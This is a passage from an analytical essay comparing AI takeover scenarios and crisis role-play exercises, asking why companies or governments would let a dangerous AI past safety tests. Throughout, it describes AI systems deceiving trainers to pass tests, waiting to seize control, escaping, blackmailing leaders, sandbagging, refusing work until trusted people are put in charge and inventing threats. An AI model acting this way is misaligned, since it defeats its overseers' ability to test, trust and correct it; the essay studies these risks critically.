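Christiano has called competitive pressure, in some sense, the only reason there is a problem, since people who could safely opt out would keep their land and ignore AI. But in a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said that removing almost any one of the factors he listed would still leave some risk. In his 2019 story, competition explains why a worried country can't stop without falling behind its rivals, but not why people fail to notice that their measures have become misleading, which could also happen in a world with one government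 and no rivals.

### Cotra's open assumptions

In Cotra's story, a company called Magma trains an AI called Alex on a wide range of tasks, largely by having people reward it for good results. Magma wants Alex to be safe, so when researchers catch it deceiving someone, they penalise the behaviour, create more situations that invite it, retrain Alex, and check the result in new situations. Cotra expects this to work on every fault that people can detect. Eventually no test Magma can devise shows Alex doing anything wrong.

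But Alex has learned how its training works, and it behaves in ways that look safe because doing so earns rewards. Once many copies of Alex are doing research in the outside world and people no longer follow what they do, seizing control would earn more. Magma also penalises any early attempt it catches, which teaches Alex to wait for a better opportunity.

Cotra argues that a takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions hold, one of which is that this kind of training can produce an AI as powerful as Alex. The other two are "racing forward", in which companies don't pause before the point where their models could defeat all of humanity, and "naive safety effort", in which they work hard on everyday safety but take only the most obvious steps against a takeover. She adopts these two "not because I believe they are true", but to set aside arguments about how people would respond to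 warning signs and look at what happens if they take no special precautions.

Cotra states this assumption openly, which is more honest than writing a weak scene, because nobody can mistake the assumption for evidence. Her readers know which claims they have accepted for the sake of argument, while a reader absorbed in the committee scene in *AI 2027* may mistake it for a forecast.

A sceptic has less to inspect when a scenario assumes a company's decision instead of showing how it was made. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote out the October debate, so a reader can notice what the executives left out. Cotra includes no such meeting at Magma and stipulates that the company keeps going. Her story is therefore stronger on whether ordinary tests would catch a deceptive AI, since nobody can blame the result on panic, but it can't explain why a company would keep going.

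She does defend the assumptions elsewhere in the essay. If such an AI can be built, she expects someone, perhaps an authoritarian government, to try, and everyone else to feel at least some pressure to build it first. The least cautious developers would then pull ahead, so the leading systems would have had only minimal safety work. The evidence might not settle whether those systems were safe, because good test results would be as ambiguous as they were for Agent-3. With large profits or a military advantage at stake, people would be tempted to choose the comforting interpretation.

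This argument is better than what most of the dramatised scenes offer, but it is short, and Cotra defers some of her reasons. In a later interview with Robert Wiblin, she discussed the plan that leading AI companies describe for superintelligence, which is to move much of their AI labour from speeding up progress to protecting against its dangers once AI can automate AI research. A company racing in Cotra's sense would find that point the worst possible moment to change course.

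### How much pressure a plot needs

Clarke and Martin compared seven takeover scenarios in two 2021 posts, including Christiano's two and the slow and fast versions of the Production Web. They noticed that competition and speed can each explain why people don't stop a takeover. If one AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful within days, the author hardly needs competition, since nobody has time to respond. If the takeover lasts years, the author has to explain why so many people keep using a dangerous technology.

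They argue that when competition is weaker and decisions are wiser, a takeover requires a more capable AI whose faults are harder to correct. They think the slow Production Web needs very strong competitive pressure, because automation continues for years despite obvious signs that people are losing control. The first half of Christiano's story needs less pressure in their view, because it has few visible disasters and the situation stays ambiguous.

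These rankings are inferences from the plots, and they can change. In another of Christiano's stories, a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist, and society responds to each such failure with a small fix. In their first post, Clarke and Martin thought this story probably needed more competitive pressure than *What failure looks like* to explain why so many warnings changed so little. In their second, they thought it assumed less, because people cooperate on the fixes. Both readings make sense, so "strong competitive pressure" can mean little more than the amount of pressure a story needs to reach its ending.

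They also doubt that people would keep deploying such AI after a series of worsening accidents. They compare that scenario to an imagined history in which the United States and the Soviet Union used nuclear weapons in every war where these offered a temporary advantage.

*Threat Model Literature Review* (2022), by DeepMind researchers, lists strengths and weaknesses of all these stories except *Gradual Disempowerment*, which came later. The reviewers judged the stories only as guides for alignment research. They credit Cotra with stating her assumptions clearly and arguing strongly from them, and they consider those assumptions pessimistic but not implausible. They find Critch's story plausible because similar problems, such as those with fossil fuel companies, already exist without advanced AI. They support the first half of Christiano's story by pointing out that people in science and on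 social media already chase what is easy to measure.

But their doubts about that first half are serious. If no AI is actively working against people, why couldn't people keep improving the measures, perhaps with AI's help? Would the result be much worse than a society run by shareholders and corrupt officials? Christiano himself writes that, in the short term, the change looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying.

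The reviewers report that commenters on Critch's story thought the danger would disappear if each AI reliably did what its owner wanted. A company run by such an AI would automate and trade as efficiently as any other, but it would still be working for its shareholders, who presumably want to keep their drinking water. Critch replied that people have to solve both problems, making AI systems do what their owners want and getting the owners to cooperate. Pollution is a fair example of why the second matters, since a company can serve its shareholders faithfully while harming everyone else. It is harder to believe that such harm could go as far as extinction, because the shareholders would die too.

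### What safety researchers thought likely

In August 2020, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked 135 researchers working on AI safety and governance which of these stories they considered most likely, and 75 replied. Their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable permanent loss, and to divide the probability among the possible causes.

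On average, respondents gave 16% to a single superintelligence taking over, 18% to the slow decline in the first half of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, and 16% to the second half. War and misuse together got 26%, and other causes 25%. The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. They assume that an AI catastrophe happens, so someone who thought one almost impossible could still have given 18% to the slow decline.

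Individual respondents had strong opinions, even though the averages were split roughly evenly, and 96% gave at least one scenario a probability of 10% or less. The options also overlapped, and some of the "other" answers were variations on the listed stories. The Production Web wasn't among the options. No question covered how a safety check would fail, so the survey can't show whether these researchers blamed competition.

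Astral Codex Ten points out in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* that earlier surveys had questioned AI experts in general, whereas this one went to people who had chosen to work on the dangers. That matters because *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025) finds that AI experts who know least about safety research also worry least about a catastrophe. The paper adds that data are still lacking on which scenarios experts find most plausible. The survey answers are also old, since respondents gave them in 2020, before the public had used ChatGPT.

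### Customers, courts and angry citizens

A hospital or a bank may choose an AI that rarely makes mistakes over a cheaper or faster one, and companies then gain from being careful. Critch acknowledges that competition has sometimes raised safety standards, and that it works differently across industries.

Cotra's story gives a good reason to doubt that customer demand would keep safety checks in place. Magma does everything that customers who care about reliability could ask of it, because an AI that deletes a client's code or insults people won't sell. But customers pay to fix faults they can see, and they can't reward a company for preventing a takeover that hasn't happened. Their demand therefore leads to a lot of testing, but of a kind that Alex passes. This argument applies less well to the automated firms of *Gradual Disempowerment*, where the check is a person reviewing ordinary decisions,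 and customers might well notice if that review stopped.

Courts might also restrain companies, since people can sue over an injury whatever the product costs. Critch thinks courts couldn't, because American competition law focuses on harm to consumers, and consumers in his story enjoy cheap goods. But this argument doesn't rule out injury suits. Liability works best, though, when the victim and the fault can be identified, so it would be hard to sue over humans having less influence over the economy than they had ten years ago.

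Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes the broadest objection in *Why do we need social singularity*. He criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for including only the feedback that makes things worse, so that people lose their work and influence and hardly resist. He argues that disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers whose union demanded rules on AI in 2023. The workers whom AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. Lay-offs may provoke resistance even if AI didn't cause them, as long as the public blames it.

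The history is less encouraging than Jedlička needs, because the Luddites lost, and he says himself that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived. He also imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose jobs and investments depend on the technology, and they would vote too. In discussing resistance, Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and opinion, and they think a state with AI police could eventually stop a protest before it began. But their argument depends on governments automating the police before large numbers of people lose their jobs. If the job losses come first, those people can still strike, vote and appeal to officers who may refuse an order.

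Jedlička also points out that countries differ. The European Union and China both have binding rules on AI, so the "regulatory vacuum" in which Kulveit and colleagues place AI systems does not exist everywhere. He expects AI to spread at different speeds in different places, which makes a single worldwide loss of control less likely. Critch would answer that strict countries fall behind and give in. That is plausible for a small country whose companies can leave, but a bloc as large as the European Union can impose conditions on anyone who wants to sell there. Critch doesn't say how far behind such a bloc would have to fall before it gave in. Christiano's reference to military weakness is more troubling, because a country content to be poorer may still fear a neighbour with better weapons.

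The DeepMind reviewers ask why people in the second half of Christiano's story don't regulate the most important infrastructure, for instance by requiring that humans make military decisions, and Christiano doesn't say. Such a rule would be far narrower than supervising the whole economy, and it wouldn't require anyone to give up cheap goods. It might also prevent the worst outcome, since he expects the final collapse to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when automated systems fail one after another.

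Critch's "Flash War" suggests that the rule would have to do more than leave the decision to a human. In its scenario, two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each threatens to destroy the other if attacked. In one version, the machines retaliate automatically. In the other, human officers decide, under public instructions to retaliate if the system reports an attack. In both versions, the system malfunctions and reports an attack that isn't happening, and everyone dies.

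## War and economic shock in foresight reports and crisis scenarios

In Critch's "Flash War", a false alarm starts a war that ends almost at once, so nobody has time to use it as a reason for skipping a test. A longer war or a deep recession could provide that reason, but few authors use either to explain how a dangerous system got past a test.

### Ten endings and one war

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues wrote *Advanced AI* (2025) for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, to help policymakers prepare for different futures. *Advanced AI* describes five scenarios for the coming years, each with two endings.

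| Scenario and ending | War or near-war | Economic trouble | What happens to checks on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau: A Bright Winter | None | A downturn, then a crash in AI shares | No change described |
| Plateau: Decentralised Mayhem | None, but cyberattacks strain relations | A downturn | Governments ban the open publication of large models |
| Big AI: The Agent Economy | None | Unemployment rises while the economy grows | No change described |
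| Big AI: Silicon Blackmail | None | AI companies threaten to cause it | Governments weaken their rules |
| Diplomacy: Licensed Utopia | None | Some unemployment late on | After an AI escapes, countries agree on licences and audits |
| Diplomacy: Unstable Pause | Officials fear a war over Taiwan | None | The US President loosens a ban on deployment |
| Arms Race: Hot War | The US and China fight over Taiwan | Investors expect turbulence | Safety work has already lapsed, and AI systems attack without review |
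| Arms Race: Multipolar World | A blockade and a nuclear standoff | Markets crash | Outside auditors enter data centres |
| Take-off: both endings | None | Unemployment and a stock-market crash | Companies do very little checking from the start |

States fight each other in one of the ten endings, and AI systems seize power outright in a different one, Loss of Control, the darker ending of Take-off. In that ending, AI systems kill or blackmail dozens of leaders, without any war beforehand, and then build a successor that takes over the Earth. The stock market crashes after a bioterrorist attack that nearly succeeds, but nobody skips a test because of it, and the rest of the economy is booming.

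The companies in Take-off had been running only "minimal checks" for years, because they would not accept any delay that might give a rival a six-month advantage. Özcan and colleagues list this among the scenario's baseline assumptions. Like Cotra, they treat the race as a premise.

The Centre for Future Generations chose not to assign likelihoods, so the fact that one of the ten endings is a war does not mean that war has a 10% chance. Its team started with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI would make AI research at least three times faster. These allow 512 combinations, which the team discarded or grouped using its own judgement. At first it assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but it added the second ending after outside experts suggested that the two countries might be more restrained. Kokotajlo was one of the experts who gave feedback, so any resemblance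 to *AI 2027* is only weak evidence for either.

### A war that people fight

Hot War begins in mid-2028, when Chinese troops land on Taiwan. Both sides have already automated most of their command structures, and they retaliate within seconds. People can't keep up, so "Cyber systems execute attacks with zero review." Human approval of each attack disappears, but nobody deploys a system that testers wanted to hold back. Özcan and colleagues don't identify anyone who authorised the attacks without review.

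The broader neglect of safety predates China's invasion, so the war did not cause it. Earlier in 2028, while both governments were racing towards superhuman AI, safety had already been "sidelined in the face of geopolitical urgency".

According to the Centre for Future Generations, the invasion also slows AI progress. It disrupts supply chains, so the computing power used for training grows more slowly, and progress in automating AI research stops abruptly. Chinese missiles hit several American data centres. In Open Frontier, one of the five futures from the Government Office for Science, geopolitical conflict likewise makes computing power scarce, and AI progress slows after 2028. An author who wants a war to speed up a takeover therefore has to explain how AI developers still get enough chips and electricity.

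*Artificial Escalation* (2023), a short film with a detailed written backstory, comes closer to showing an untested system in use. It was made for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, and it ends in nuclear war between the United States and China.

The film's best-known machine, an AI called TLDR that advises American commanders, has passed a test, unlike the film's untested machine. A military committee approves its contract in 2027, in peacetime. Its makers train it until its advice closely matches that of human experts, and after it enters full use in 2030 it gives good advice in several tense incidents. Then, in October 2032, it faces a crisis of a kind its test didn't cover and receives data unlike anything in its training. It recommends DEFCON 2, the second-highest state of alert, and officers accept the recommendation as if it were an order.

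TLDR's designers also let it raise alert levels without human approval, since they saw raising an alert as "just" a precaution. For more serious steps short of killing people, they programmed it to overreact because they assumed an operator could always refuse.

A Chinese drone malfunctions and strays into Taiwanese airspace, and Taiwan shoots it down. China's cyber command has been looking for an excuse to try out an untested, experimental AI that breaks into military networks, and it uses the shootdown as one. It has also made the trial a priority in China's advisory AI, which therefore proposes the attack when it would otherwise have recommended something else. The hacking system gets into America's nuclear command network. Its makers had discouraged it from entering such networks but had not made it impossible.

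In this scene, the commanders launch the attack to test the system in the field. They want to learn how well it works against the joint Taiwanese and American network, which they can't do in a laboratory. That is a good reason to use an experimental system instead of an older one, but the war hasn't started yet, and a minor clash and some curiosity are enough to make them attack.

Leaders again turn to a new AI tool after a Chinese underwater drone sinks an American submarine. While the President's advisers argue about how to respond, the American cyber command offers new AI-enabled tools that could disable some of China's missiles, and the President approves their use. The backstory doesn't mention whether anyone had tested the tools. They disable 176 warheads, which helps convince China that America is attempting a first strike. The tools worked as promised, so more testing wouldn't have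 prevented this.

In the film, about an hour and a half passes between the stray drone and the first Chinese nuclear launch. A war this short can't explain why anyone skipped several weeks of tests, because every system that matters must already be in place when the war begins. *‘Artificial Escalation’* (2023), an article about the film in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that testing offers little protection. Two carefully tested systems could still push each other to extremes, as trading algorithms did in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. No AI in the film wants power. In the article's account, people lose control by willingly handing it over while believing they still have it.

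### A war that people fear

Unstable Pause is the best example of a fear of war weakening a check. After an AI called Nova copies itself out of its company's control and steals about $140,000, the United States and China agree to stop their companies from publicly releasing more capable models, but development inside the companies continues. By 2031 the leading American company, FrontierAI, has a system that can do research as well as specialised scientists, and enough computing power to run tens of thousands of copies at about fifty times human speed.

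FrontierAI's chief executive asks the new President to allow wide deployment, promising enormous growth and a scientific lead over China. Some national security officials already believe that AI could decide a conflict over Taiwan within two years. The President consults for several weeks, then approves a twelve-month pilot. FrontierAI is allowed to run a limited number of copies for approved scientific projects, in government data centres with no outside connection, while a federal testing centre receives continuous monitoring data. China announces a similar pilot within days.

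Özcan and colleagues describe who asked, who decided and what compromise they reached, which is more detail than most scenarios give. But they don't describe what the President knew about the system's safety, even though its developers can no longer read the reasoning of most advanced models. The decision therefore counts as argued rather than shown. It would probably have been the same without the fear of war, since the chief executive argues on the grounds of growth and staying ahead of China, and Taiwan doesn't come up in their account of the meeting. The story ends before anyone finds out whether the pilot was a mistake.

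In Multipolar World, a closer brush with war has the opposite effect. China blockades Taiwan, America issues a 72-hour ultimatum, and the Chinese President threatens to use nuclear weapons unless America stops its secret AI projects. The American President backs down. Both countries pause some of their military AI programmes, and auditors from other countries move into data centres and chip factories. The two governments give the auditors more authority in response to each new crisis. This ending shares its history with Hot War, including the neglect of safety, up to the month before the crisis, so the arms race alone doesn't determine whether a confrontation removes or adds checks.

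In *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research treats war mainly as an outcome. He describes the typical way he expects an AI catastrophe to happen, if one does. Within six months to three years, AI goes from transforming the economy to far exceeding human ability, and every danger grows at once. This might end in war, misuse by a government or criminal group, a seizure of power by one company or country, or an AI that nobody controls, and he can't predict which.

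In Hobbhahn's scenario, the checks fail for ordinary reasons before war breaks out. The safeguards always seem good enough to justify deploying the next, slightly stronger system. AI systems regularly deceive their users or try to switch off their restrictions, but developers keep using them because "they are also really good at coding". The military cares more about capability than safety, but no general overrules a test. Hobbhahn doesn't identify any decision-makers and concedes that he has no exact story, only many small failures that add up.

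He does predict that, if anyone survives to write the history, it will include excuses such as "my hands were bound because the other country was racing", or that the military would not have allowed a pause. He thinks such claims would be partly true and partly self-serving. This is a reason for caution about the grade "argued". A character who blames the enemy may be describing the pressure accurately or avoiding responsibility, and readers can't tell which if the story includes only the excuse.

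### A threat that an AI invents or exaggerates

In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 frightens the American military with reports of new Chinese weapons. Hobbhahn expects any misaligned AI to try something similar, because it would gain from telling everyone how dangerous it is to come second. He covers this in one sentence and doesn't say whom the AI would persuade or what they would then stop checking.

An AI can also exaggerate a threat without intending to deceive anyone. In *Artificial Escalation*, the American and Chinese advisory systems each treat the other side's precautions as preparations for an attack, though neither system would gain from a war. The result for the officers is much the same as if the systems had deceived them, but the remedy is different. Better training data or a rule that the system must report when it can't assess a situation reliably might have helped TLDR, while a deceptive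 system could learn to get around both.

If an AI invents an enemy threat, the lie can explain why officials give the AI more power or rush its successor into service, but not how it got past its first test. Officials will believe an AI's account of enemy weapons only if they already rely on it for intelligence, so somebody must have approved it for that work earlier. In one of the CFG scenarios, a system for military logistics and targeting does not get past its trials, because an internal audit finds that it keeps recommending strategies that favour the company behind it, even against the national interest.

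A company may release a powerful AI even without pressure from an enemy. In Take-off, the President asks FrontierAI to release its most powerful internal system, Pantheon, because he worries about how much power the company is keeping to itself. The chief executive resists until Pantheon persuades him. By then he has been asking it for strategic advice for months, and senior engineers defer to its judgement.

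### What a wartime waiver would need

None of these stories fully describes how a real or imagined war could lead to a dangerous system getting past a test. The invented examples below show what such a scene would need to include.

| Kind of war | Who has the authority | Check removed | Expected gain | Why the tested older system won't do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fought | A defence minister with emergency powers | The last six weeks of trials | Stopping the drones that now get through | The enemy has learned to evade it |
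| Feared | A president who can suspend a ban | An outside review before deployment | A working defence by the date of an expected invasion | It needs more trained operators than the army can find by then |
| Invented by an AI | A general who relies on the AI's reports | Tests of the AI's successor | Protection from a weapon that doesn't exist | The AI reports that the weapon defeats it |

The last column is the hardest to fill convincingly, and most scenario writers leave it out. Armies know the faults of their older equipment and have people trained to use it, so a commander needs a strong reason to replace it with something that might fail in battle. The writer also has to explain why the army can't try the new system at one base while testing continues elsewhere.

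Skipping tests is harder to justify when a war is only feared than when it has begun. A government that expects an invasion in two years can usually spare six weeks for tests. It might not feel able to if it thought the enemy's AI would be ready first, but then the author is explaining the haste by a rival's breakthrough, and the war is only the reason the government cares about it. If the AI itself both reports the threat and supplies the proof that existing defences are useless, the author has to explain why nobody checks its reports against satellite pictures or human spies.

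The waiver can lead to a takeover only if the system is also capable of one. An untested program that aims anti-aircraft guns could kill many people by mistake, but it couldn't run a country. The army would have to deploy a much more general AI and connect it to more than one weapon.

### Crashes and mass unemployment

Nobody in these scenarios waives a safety test because of a crash or mass unemployment. In Plateau, a trade war and a downturn make investors less willing to pay for huge AI projects. Data centres that already had funding go ahead, but by late 2026 companies can't afford to keep training larger models. The Centre for Future Generations considered 25 factors that might shape the future, including a global economic crisis. It left the crisis out of its final nine because it expected the main effect to be less money for AI.

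A lack of money can also reduce safety checks. In Slow Burn, a scenario from the Government Office for Science, a market correction in 2028 tightens credit and destroys many start-ups, and "[i]nvestment cutbacks have constrained safety research." No particular person or company decides to constrain it. The damage is limited because progress has slowed and defences mostly keep up with attacks. The scenario scores four out of five for security, where five is the safest.

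Unemployment tends to turn people against AI. In Slow Burn, populist parties campaign against AI, which discourages some organisations from using it. In the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, an earlier set published in 2025, automation disrupts the workforce and causes a strong public backlash. In Transformation Economy, from the newer set, many more office workers lose their jobs, but the AI systems are generally safe, so the job losses don't lead to a dangerous release.

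Silicon Blackmail comes closest to using economic shock, although the shock is only threatened. Three American companies control about 85% of the advanced AI market. When the European Union tries to limit their use of data for training, they warn that they may have to withdraw, and European businesses that depend on them predict millions of lost jobs. After months of talks, the EU weakens its rules. Several American states then propose compulsory audits and bias tests for AI used in hiring and lending. The companies threaten to leave those states too, and no state wants to bear that loss alone.

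This explanation matters a lot to the plot, because the EU would probably have kept its rules if the companies had been easy to replace. It is also well argued, and explains clearly who makes the threat and why governments give in. But the rules concern privacy and discrimination, so they wouldn't have detected a power-seeking AI, and in this ending the companies gain power rather than an AI.

Economic trouble could also weaken society's checks without anyone deciding to remove them. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) considers what might happen if AI caused many kinds of harm at once, such as unemployment, cyberattacks and disinformation, and each made the others worse. Inequality could lead to unrest and even attempted coups. Institutions could run out of staff and money, as British hospitals nearly did at the worst points of the Covid pandemic. Wealthy people, protected from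 most of the harm, might see little need to act.

Bales argues that an AI takeover would be easier in such a society because people would be slower to recognise the danger and agree on a response, so the AI would need less ability to succeed. The inspectors in this account have too many other emergencies to deal with, though they keep their jobs and no one waives a test. Bales acknowledges that dramatic accidents might also make people more careful and encourage better regulation, but sets this possibility aside to focus on how things could go wrong. The paper therefore explains how a crisis could weaken checks but doesn't establish how often this happens.

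Economic shock may be so rare as an excuse for skipping tests for several reasons. A crash makes it harder to pay for the huge training runs that most takeover stories require. It also unfolds over months or years, so waiting a few weeks for test results does less harm than it would in a war. If AI caused the job losses, a government that rushes out more of it will lose votes. Many authors also expect AI to make countries richer, and the hope of growth gives their characters a simpler motive. In Unstable Pause, FrontierAI's chief executive uses that hope without needing a recession.

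The choice of texts may also matter. Many of these authors specialise in AI safety or security and know more about military rivalry than about banking crises. Some have also commented on each other's drafts. A wider search might find a story in which a financial crash leads to a waiver.

The lack of money explains why a crash would delay the training of a new system, but not why it would delay the release of one that a company has already trained. A company close to bankruptcy would have a strong reason to sell its new model before the tests were complete. It couldn't rely on its older model, because in Open Frontier businesses switch to cheaper models that anyone can download, and the leading developers lose much of their value. To write this scene, an author would need a lender with a deadline, a safety team whose objections the board could overrule, and a customer willing to pay in advance.

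Governments could face a similar choice. In a short story that a reader posted under Hobbhahn's essay, robots cause mass unemployment, people reject a basic income because they want their jobs back, and the government bans automation. The jobs don't return, countries that still allow automation outcompete the country that banned it, and that country's research companies move abroad. A government in that position might well lift the ban before anyone had checked the systems it was allowing again.

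## Role-play exercises: what people choose

In a written scenario, the writer invents both the pressure on a company or government and its response. In a tabletop exercise, people playing the President, the head of an AI company or the AI itself choose the response, including whether to skip a safety test, without a plot to follow. Such exercises can therefore help check whether the decisions in a story like *AI 2027* are plausible.

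The organisers still decide a great deal, including which actors take part, how close the rival is and how fast time passes. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing the AI in a session based on *AI 2027*, where each half-hour round covered a few months. At three months a round, three weeks of safety tests would last about seven minutes. Players who also have to deal with spies, foreign governments and an angry public may never get round to arguing about the tests.

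Adler rolled dice to find out what his AI valued. It wasn't evil, but it would choose its own survival over the good of humanity. The roll set the AI's values before the players chose whether to test it, so with a luckier roll, the company could have skipped every test and come to no harm.

### Racing and making deals

Intelligence Rising is a game about competition between countries and AI companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), it usually has four teams, which represent governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A game takes four or five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, one of the game's creators, told Axios that his team had tried hard to shorten it, but "it just doesn't work".

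Over four years, the facilitators ran 43 games totaling almost 200 hours. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them hold. Good endings almost always required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete. This supports the common claim that a developer with a rival finds it hard to slow down alone. But the game is about a race, so every team had rivals from the start. The facilitators would also have needed to run games without rivals to learn how much the rivals mattered.

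The AI Futures Project has run its own exercise more than 30 times, usually with 8 to 14 players over about four hours. Past players include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. Play begins in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* timeline. An American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human, and China has stolen a copy and is close behind. Both sides are already using their AIs to speed up research, so the decision to use such a system internally has been made before the players start.

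Most sessions end with superintelligence. In some, governments barely react and the leading company ends up with the power. The AI follows human intentions in some sessions but not others. Cyberattacks occur in every session, Taiwan sometimes faces an invasion, and a few sessions reach a world war. Every session starts with the same close rival, so the rival's presence doesn't determine the ending. It may still explain why most groups continue until they reach superintelligence, but so may the four-hour format, since pausing early would leave a dozen people with much less to do.

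The organisers of these games report themes and endings, but not how often players skipped a test, so their results are more useful for understanding players' reasons than for estimating how common such decisions would be.

### Two attempts at a pause

The government that wanted to stop differed between two sessions of the AI Futures exercise. In one, it was the American government, which was more worried about AI and more competent than the organisers expect it to be in reality. It proposed an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. China made a counterproposal, but even Brazil, its economic partner, was afraid to oppose the United States. China had good reason to accept the American terms, since America would probably win the race otherwise. The pause succeeded and the humans won easily.

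In the other session, China was the worried and competent government, and found both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. The AIs won easily. China had less computing power and influence abroad, and nothing to offer an American government that didn't care much about the risk of a takeover. One organiser thought China could have pushed harder for a deal early on, but play began only about nine months before superintelligence.

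Both sessions had a foreign rival, but only the first had a pause, even though the rival in the second wanted to stop, as China does in the race ending of *AI 2027*. The deciding factor seems to have been how seriously Washington took the danger. But the organisers had set Washington's attitude for the first session, so the success of the pause is weak evidence of whether a real President would propose one. With only one session of each kind, luck and the players' skill may also have mattered.

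The American companies in the second session did test their AI. It wanted power but observed some ethical limits, and the tests mainly looked for flagrant misbehaviour that it would have avoided anyway. It passed, in the terms used for the written scenarios, and then gained influence by advising people. The AIs exploited every conflict between humans. Running the same tests for longer would have made no difference.

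Some delays come from the AI player and have little to do with human caution. In one game, the Western AI had good values, but the other players didn't know this. Whenever they tried to find out what it could do, it announced that it was sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability). This horrified them because they took it as a sign of misalignment. The player explained afterwards that the AI had been trying to ensure a smooth transition. In another game, the American AI refused to do any more work on capabilities until the companies put people it trusted in charge.

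### Officials hear about a Chinese breakthrough

RAND, an American research organisation, runs shorter exercises about crises involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Ten to sixteen participants spend two hours advising the President, often playing cabinet-level officials. Rich Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. Girven says the aim is preparedness, not prediction.

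*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise about a rival's push for AGI. Participants first learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. In the second round, a leading American company says it has already built AGI and asks the government for help.

Participants disagreed about what to do, although they had all received the same news about China. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. In *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee splits in much the same way over DeepCent.

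Participants also had to judge how much time they had. Those who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. This is the closest the exercise comes to waiving a safety check, but Predd and colleagues don't describe the procedures as safety reviews. Participants often wanted to relax energy regulations too, which would help companies power their data centres but wouldn't exempt an AI from testing.

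The news from China and the company's claim also made participants want to check more. They had to decide whether the technical claims were true, and they wanted a government that could understand the most advanced AI for itself. An official who examines a system to find out whether it is AGI may also notice that it is dangerous. But capability and safety are different questions, and an impressive result could just as well persuade the government to fund the company.

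### A cyberattack with no known author

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a role-play exercise in which AI systems have already escaped human control. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In one group, all eleven participants had worked in government, while another had one government staff member and eleven analysts, nine of them junior.

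At the start, participants learn that a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The attack has hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Similar attacks have occurred abroad, and nobody knows who is responsible. An expert briefs the group and answers questions, and a facilitator playing the National Security Advisor leads a discussion of the options.

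All four groups argued about who was behind the attack, because the answer determined the response. They considered a Chinese attack an act of war and wanted to be ready to prevent further Chinese moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, America might need a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, America would have to work with China quickly to secure networks around the world. Participants didn't think the government could prepare to fight China and cooperate closely with it at the same time.

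Participants looked for measures that would make sense in every case, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of essential services. They also wanted to shut down the most vulnerable machines, but doubted that the government knew which ones those were or could get their owners to switch them off. Several proposals would have disrupted the economy, and they asked for estimates of the damage first.

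The second round is set a week later. Investigators have traced the attack to autonomous AI agents, which are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals. All four groups now favoured cooperation with China and wished a private channel to Beijing already existed. They also wanted to attack the agents, and the options they considered ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by this stage.

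No one can waive a safety test in this exercise, because the dangerous system is already loose. But the first round suggests how a warning shot might fail to make people more careful. If officials blame China for harm that an AI caused, they may prepare for war and see a stronger American AI as part of the answer. If they learn a week later that an AI was responsible, it may be too late to change course.

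In every run, at least some participants argued that America would need AI to defend itself against AI-enabled attacks, and they wanted plans for developing and deploying it quickly. Smith and colleagues don't describe anyone asking how the government would test these defensive systems first. Such an emergency could therefore shorten the testing of the next AI, much as Washington rushes Elara-3 into wider use in one of the *AI 2027* variants. The exercise didn't include a question about testing, so it doesn't show that these officials would have skipped the tests.

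### Where play begins

| Exercise | Sessions covered | Opening situation | Can players still stop a dangerous AI before it is used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | Countries and companies are competing | Yes |
| AI Futures Project | More than 30 | China has stolen an AI that is already in use at an American company | Only its successors |
| RAND, Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a huge AGI programme | Possibly, by setting conditions for government support |
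| RAND, Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack has killed 26 people | No |
| RAND, Viral Uplift | 10 | Someone has accidentally released a virus that an AI generated | No |

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten RAND exercises with 119 participants. The exercises start after the damage because RAND expects the American government to develop much of its AI policy in response to crises. That is a sensible way to prepare officials, but it leaves out the decision to skip safety testing, which takeover stories most need to explain. The exercises produced suggestions such as earlier warning of outbreaks, closer monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread, and better counterintelligence. These measures could limit the harm from a dangerous AI, but they don't test it before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's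 *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes another exercise about responding to an incident, in this case a possible loss of control at a leading AI company.

### Would they do it in real life?

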